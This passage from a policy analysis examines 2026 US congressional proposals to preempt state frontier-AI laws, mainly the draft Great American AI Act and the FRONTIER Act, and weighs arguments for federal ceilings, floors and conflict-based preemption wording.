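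On 4 June Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired on the same schedule unless Congress renewed them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two software and technology trade groups among the draft's supporters, and the AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among the critics of its preemption of state law. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

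On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat a state law like Colorado's AI Act as already preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its section 9 is the model for the ceiling in the table above. That section wouldn't affect generally applicable laws, rules on the use of AI, protections for minors, or a state's own purchases. Obernolte and Trahan also dropped the three-year limit, so the preemption would last until Congress repealed it.

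Trump and six technology chief executives then reached a voluntary accord in September. AP reports that it left room for later regulation and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing." A voluntary agreement can't displace state law and doesn't give outsiders a legal right to see anything.

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in the midterm elections on 3 November, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan summarized a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would turn the act's ceiling into a floor. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures about AI systems that help to build their successors, according to a Politico report cited in the roundup. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. She had not released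 the full text by 29 November, so nobody outside the negotiations could check how the floor would work.

The July bill will expire with the current Congress in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Overriding a Trump veto of a Democratic bill would require 11 Republican votes in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Democrats will therefore still be able to offer preemption, and a short list with a ceiling could come back as a compromise.

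### One national rule or fifty

The industry's main argument for a ceiling is consistency. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a panel on 1 December that the goal is a harmonized national approach, not preemption itself. He warned that conflicting rules fall hardest on small businesses and could lead some services to leave a state, according to Keith. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, argued similarly in March that innovators need certainty that only Congress can provide.

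CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws as a group, so it doesn't measure what the government would save if Congress blocked only a few transparency rules for the largest developers.

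CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. That is still a lot for a company to follow. But Schruers's example of the problem was online safety laws that require websites to verify a user's age while restricting the personal data they may collect to do it. The three frontier laws don't conflict in that way. They share a template, and a company could meet most of their requirements with one framework and one report per model.

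The industry's argument could become stronger, because more states may pass frontier laws with different definitions and deadlines, and Democrats have just won full control of six more state governments. Congress could reasonably standardize forms and deadlines before that happens, without limiting what a state may ask.

State legislators in both parties object to losing their powers. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 of them, from 42 states, signed a letter on 16 June against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court." "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose transparency bill died after the White House opposed it.

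NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports the views of two other Republicans, both state senators. Tracy Pennycuick of Pennsylvania said that federal action takes too long and that states see problems first. Angela Paxton of Texas dislikes a patchwork of state laws and would welcome a strong federal law, but wants states to keep their powers until one exists. Her position is hard to reconcile with a short federal list that states can't add to, because Congress would be overriding state laws without passing a strong one of its own.

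People also disagree about which level of government should handle which risks. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, which is close to the division in the July bill. This division makes sense only if the federal government actually handles the risks it takes over, and it couldn't do that with a list of languages and release dates.

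### Bullock's judgement of the June draft

Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was too broad. This is his own view, not a LawAI finding. His reasoning matters for a short list of disclosures because it shows that a federal law can provide a great deal and still not be worth the preemption.

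He thinks the draft's federal duties would have significantly improved on state law. The Commerce Department could have written detailed rules for reports and auditors that states lack the staff and expertise to match. Congress would also have started building an agency that could handle a national security emergency involving AI. A short list offers almost none of this, since publishing five answers requires few rules and little expertise.

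The drawback would have come from the phrase "specifically regulating." No existing preemption law uses it, so courts would have no direct precedent, but Bullock expects them to look at what a state law does as well as what it says. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court overturned a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, a state couldn't avoid preemption by rewriting a rule about training models as a rule about selling them.

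DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could displace the three frontier laws. The table compares Bullock's reading of the June draft with the likely effect of the July text.

| State measure | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Would displace them | Aims to displace their rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
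| California's AB 2013, on training data | Would almost certainly displace it | Would probably spare it, because its disclosures don't concern catastrophic risk |
| Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material | Would almost certainly displace it | Would spare it |
| Colorado's replacement for its AI Act | Would almost certainly displace it | Would probably spare it |
| Laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's | Might displace some of them | Would spare rules that specifically protect minors |
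| Frontier risk laws that states have yet to write | Would block them for three years | Would block them in its three subject areas, with no end date |

The FRONTIER Act is much closer to what Bullock called a very reasonable compromise, in which Congress replaces state rules on catastrophic risk with stronger federal rules on the same subjects. His verdict on the June draft therefore doesn't necessarily apply to it. But if audits, incident reports and federal minimum standards didn't justify the June draft's preemption, a16z's five questions certainly wouldn't.

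Bullock also warns against rejecting every federal bill. Without legislation, he expects officials to keep improvising as they did with Fable 5, under powers that may not survive a legal challenge. That is a strong argument for a federal law with risk disclosures and a competent agency, but it offers little support for a fact sheet, which would leave officials improvising with the same information they have now.

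### Wording the preemption clause

Legislators who agree on a floor or a ceiling can still draft it ambiguously. Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations," but California could argue that its 2025 law isn't a new obligation, or that a state duty identical to a federal one adds nothing new. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the sponsors evidently meant the bar to cover them. If Congress still wants to cover those laws, it should name them in the statute.

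The July text could also leave gaps in incident reporting. Its ban on state incident rules refers to incidents involving "an AI model," without a computing threshold, while its federal reporting duty covers only frontier developers. A court might read the ban narrowly because the clause's heading mentions frontier AI. Otherwise, neither a state nor the federal government could be counted on for a reporting requirement when a company has a dangerous model just below the threshold, because the state couldn't impose one and the federal government wouldn't.

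A gap could also open if the bill displaced state laws before their federal replacements were ready. AVERI praised the bill but asked Congress to avoid this, in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. A court could create a longer gap, because, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, nothing in the July bill ties its preemption to its federal duties. If a judge struck down the federal disclosure requirements under the First Amendment but left section 9 in force, neither Congress's rules nor the states' would apply.

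A federal floor has its own difficulty because someone has to decide which state laws are "more protective." For example, federal law might require a confidential incident report within 72 hours, while a state requires a public report within 15 days. The federal rule is faster, but the state rule informs more people. A company could spend years in court arguing that the state rule is less protective.

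Congress could avoid that comparison by asking only whether a developer can obey both laws:

> This Act displaces a state requirement only to the extent that a developer cannot comply with both, and only while the conflicting federal requirement is in force.

The developer in the example would file both reports. Butler favours a similar approach, in which Congress matches the strongest state protections and ordinary conflict rules settle direct disagreements. Companies would still have to follow several sets of rules, which Schruers would probably consider too little harmonisation. Congress could reduce the extra work by requiring states to accept a federal report for any question it covers. A developer would then write something new only when a state asked for more.
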